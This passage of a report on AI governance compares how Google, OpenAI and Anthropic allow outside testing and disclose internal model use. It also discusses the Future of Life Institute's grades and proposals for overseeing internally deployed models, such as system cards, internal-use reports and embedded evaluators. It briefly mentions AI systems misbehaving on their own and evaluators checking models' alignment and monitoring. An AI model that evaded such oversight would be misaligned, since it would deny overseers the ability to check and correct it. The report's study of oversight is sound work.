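Google does not appear to have promised employee-like access to anyone, but it did sign the White House Accord, which includes a pledge of outside review. OpenAI presents its November agreements as support for its commitments under the same accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If other signatories read the accord that way, people could reasonably expect Google to name its evaluator and publish the terms.

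Google has been more open to testing by a foreign government. Britain's AI minister confirmed that the UK AI Security Institute was testing Argon, whereas the institute had written in September that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Anthropic may not have had a free choice, because the White House had reportedly asked it and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until a US review. The Indian Express reported this in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

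Google is also testing a technical way to address secrecy. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot, announced in August 2026, that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in proprietary benchmarks. This could help when a tester wants to keep its test questions secret and a company wants to protect its model. But even a secure test score does not show what thousands of employees are doing with the model.

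| Point of comparison | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to notify governments | An aim, under the conditions in section 5.2 | The Future of Life Institute has urged it to make a commitment | It made a promise in 2024 but has since rewritten the policy |
| Public warning about an unreleased model | None known about a CCL before outside access | A warning 27 days before it began to roll out Astra | None known during the first weeks of Mythos Preview's internal use |
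| Reports on internal-use risk | Parts of the Argon report, at general release | An account of its monitoring, with assessors' reports to come | Risk Reports, some with outside reviews |
| Outside evaluators | Took part in METR's study, but has made no known pledge of employee-like access | Four organisations with limited access | Employee-like access for METR and less for others |

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

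The institute's index also compares the companies' overall safety practices. Its staff collected public documents, news reports and the survey answers up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains, although not every expert graded every domain. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then across domains.

Google received a C, the same grade as in the previous edition, with 2.01 points on a scale from 0 to 4.3. OpenAI also received a C, with 2.28 points, and Anthropic received a C+, with 2.66. All three received a C+ for risk assessment. Google trailed its rivals most in governance and accountability, where it received a C- and Anthropic a B.

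The index credits Google with extending its framework to manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment. It recommends measurable thresholds, an independent audit and an executive risk officer. Like frontierrisk, it reports that it is unclear which internal body could stop a deployment without senior executives' agreement. This matters more before release, when customers and regulators may not know about the deployment.

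The grades are reported to two decimal places but are not that precise. Experts could weigh the evidence within a domain as they liked, and the institute acknowledges that it could not verify companies' claims. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, so part of the grade reflects agreement with a political position. The evidence also predates the Argon report and the September pledges.

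In its survey answers, Google told the institute that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests and had not mentioned them in the model card summary. It also regarded Gemini 3 Pro, not 3.1 Pro, as its last "new" flagship model under the framework. A new version number therefore may not bring a new full report, and the released model may not be exactly the one Google tested.

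In another answer, Google claimed to have fully implemented version 3.1 of its framework, including the safeguards required by "the risks we have detected". That may be true, but the claim doesn't cover safeguards for risks Google has not yet found. More encouragingly, Google wrote that it does not log external evaluators' prompts or the model's replies during tests before release, which makes it harder for the company to learn the test questions and train for them.

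### Proposals that would cover internal models

Stix and colleagues want companies to write a system card before deploying a highly advanced model internally. The card would describe the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, and companies would share it and other documents with cleared staff and government agencies. The proposal would therefore cover models that are never released outside the company, and it would make Google do much of its testing earlier.

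The authors based their recommendations partly on rules for dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, which require developers to deal with some risks before a product reaches the market. They recommend that each company set up an internal board to oversee decisions about internal deployment and an internal team to supervise daily use. Access would depend on need and perhaps security clearance, which would limit leaks. Governments could offer companies energy and better security in return for disclosure. But the recommendations are addressed to the companies, so without a law each company could decide whether its model was advanced enough to need a system card.

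METR (2025) has drafted a template that developers can adapt for their own safety frameworks. It covers models that a company develops, sells or uses, and has a separate section for "internal use risk reports". A developer that adopted it could not treat release as the only reason to write a report. Maheshwari and colleagues have since written a guide to internal use reports that takes account of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They want developers to write a report whenever they deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and to argue in it that this use is safe.

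The guide covers AI systems that misbehave on their own and employees who misuse them. In a report that followed it, Google would have to justify its view that its baseline controls are enough against insiders. If Google used that report for its SB 53 summaries, officials at Cal OES would be the first outside readers. The law's confidentiality rules would address much of the concern about trade secrets.

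Demis Hassabis's July 2026 plan differs because it is tied to a model's release. He proposed a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that oversees American brokers. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Hassabis's essay led to talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a body that would test advanced models before deployment. Companies might trust a specialised body with secrets more readily than competing evaluators, and it could apply the same tests to every company.

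However, a review up to 30 days before release would start late if a company's employees were already using the model. Mythos Preview was available internally for at least 42 days before its announcement. If review had started 30 days before the announcement, reviewers would have received the model at least 12 days after employees did. Reviewers would never receive a model that a company built only for its staff. The plan could cover both cases if review began when a company first gave a model to many of its employees.

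| Proposal | Would it reach a model that is never released? | Who would receive the information? | How would it protect secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research's system cards | Yes, if the developer considers it highly advanced | Cleared employees and government agencies | By limiting access to people with a need and perhaps a clearance |
| METR's template for internal-use reports | Yes, if the developer adopts it | Depends on the developer and on any law that applies | Through confidentiality rules such as California's |
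| Hassabis's standards body | No, since review counts back from release | The standards body | By concentrating access in one specialised body |

Embedded evaluators could fill the gap before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessments of how a company monitors its internal agents, what those agents may do and whether the models are aligned. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear way to escalate serious concerns. They would work under the company's security controls, which could expose fewer secrets than sending a model or documents elsewhere.

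A quarterly report could still come too late for an urgent finding, so the escalation procedure matters more than the reporting schedule. The procedure would need to specify which government agency an evaluator may contact and whether Google could prevent that contact. Apollo Research, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), also warns that assessments may achieve little if they have no influence on a company's decisions. For an internal Gemini model, having influence would mean that an evaluator's objection could delay a high-risk deployment before Google's own governance body had approved it.
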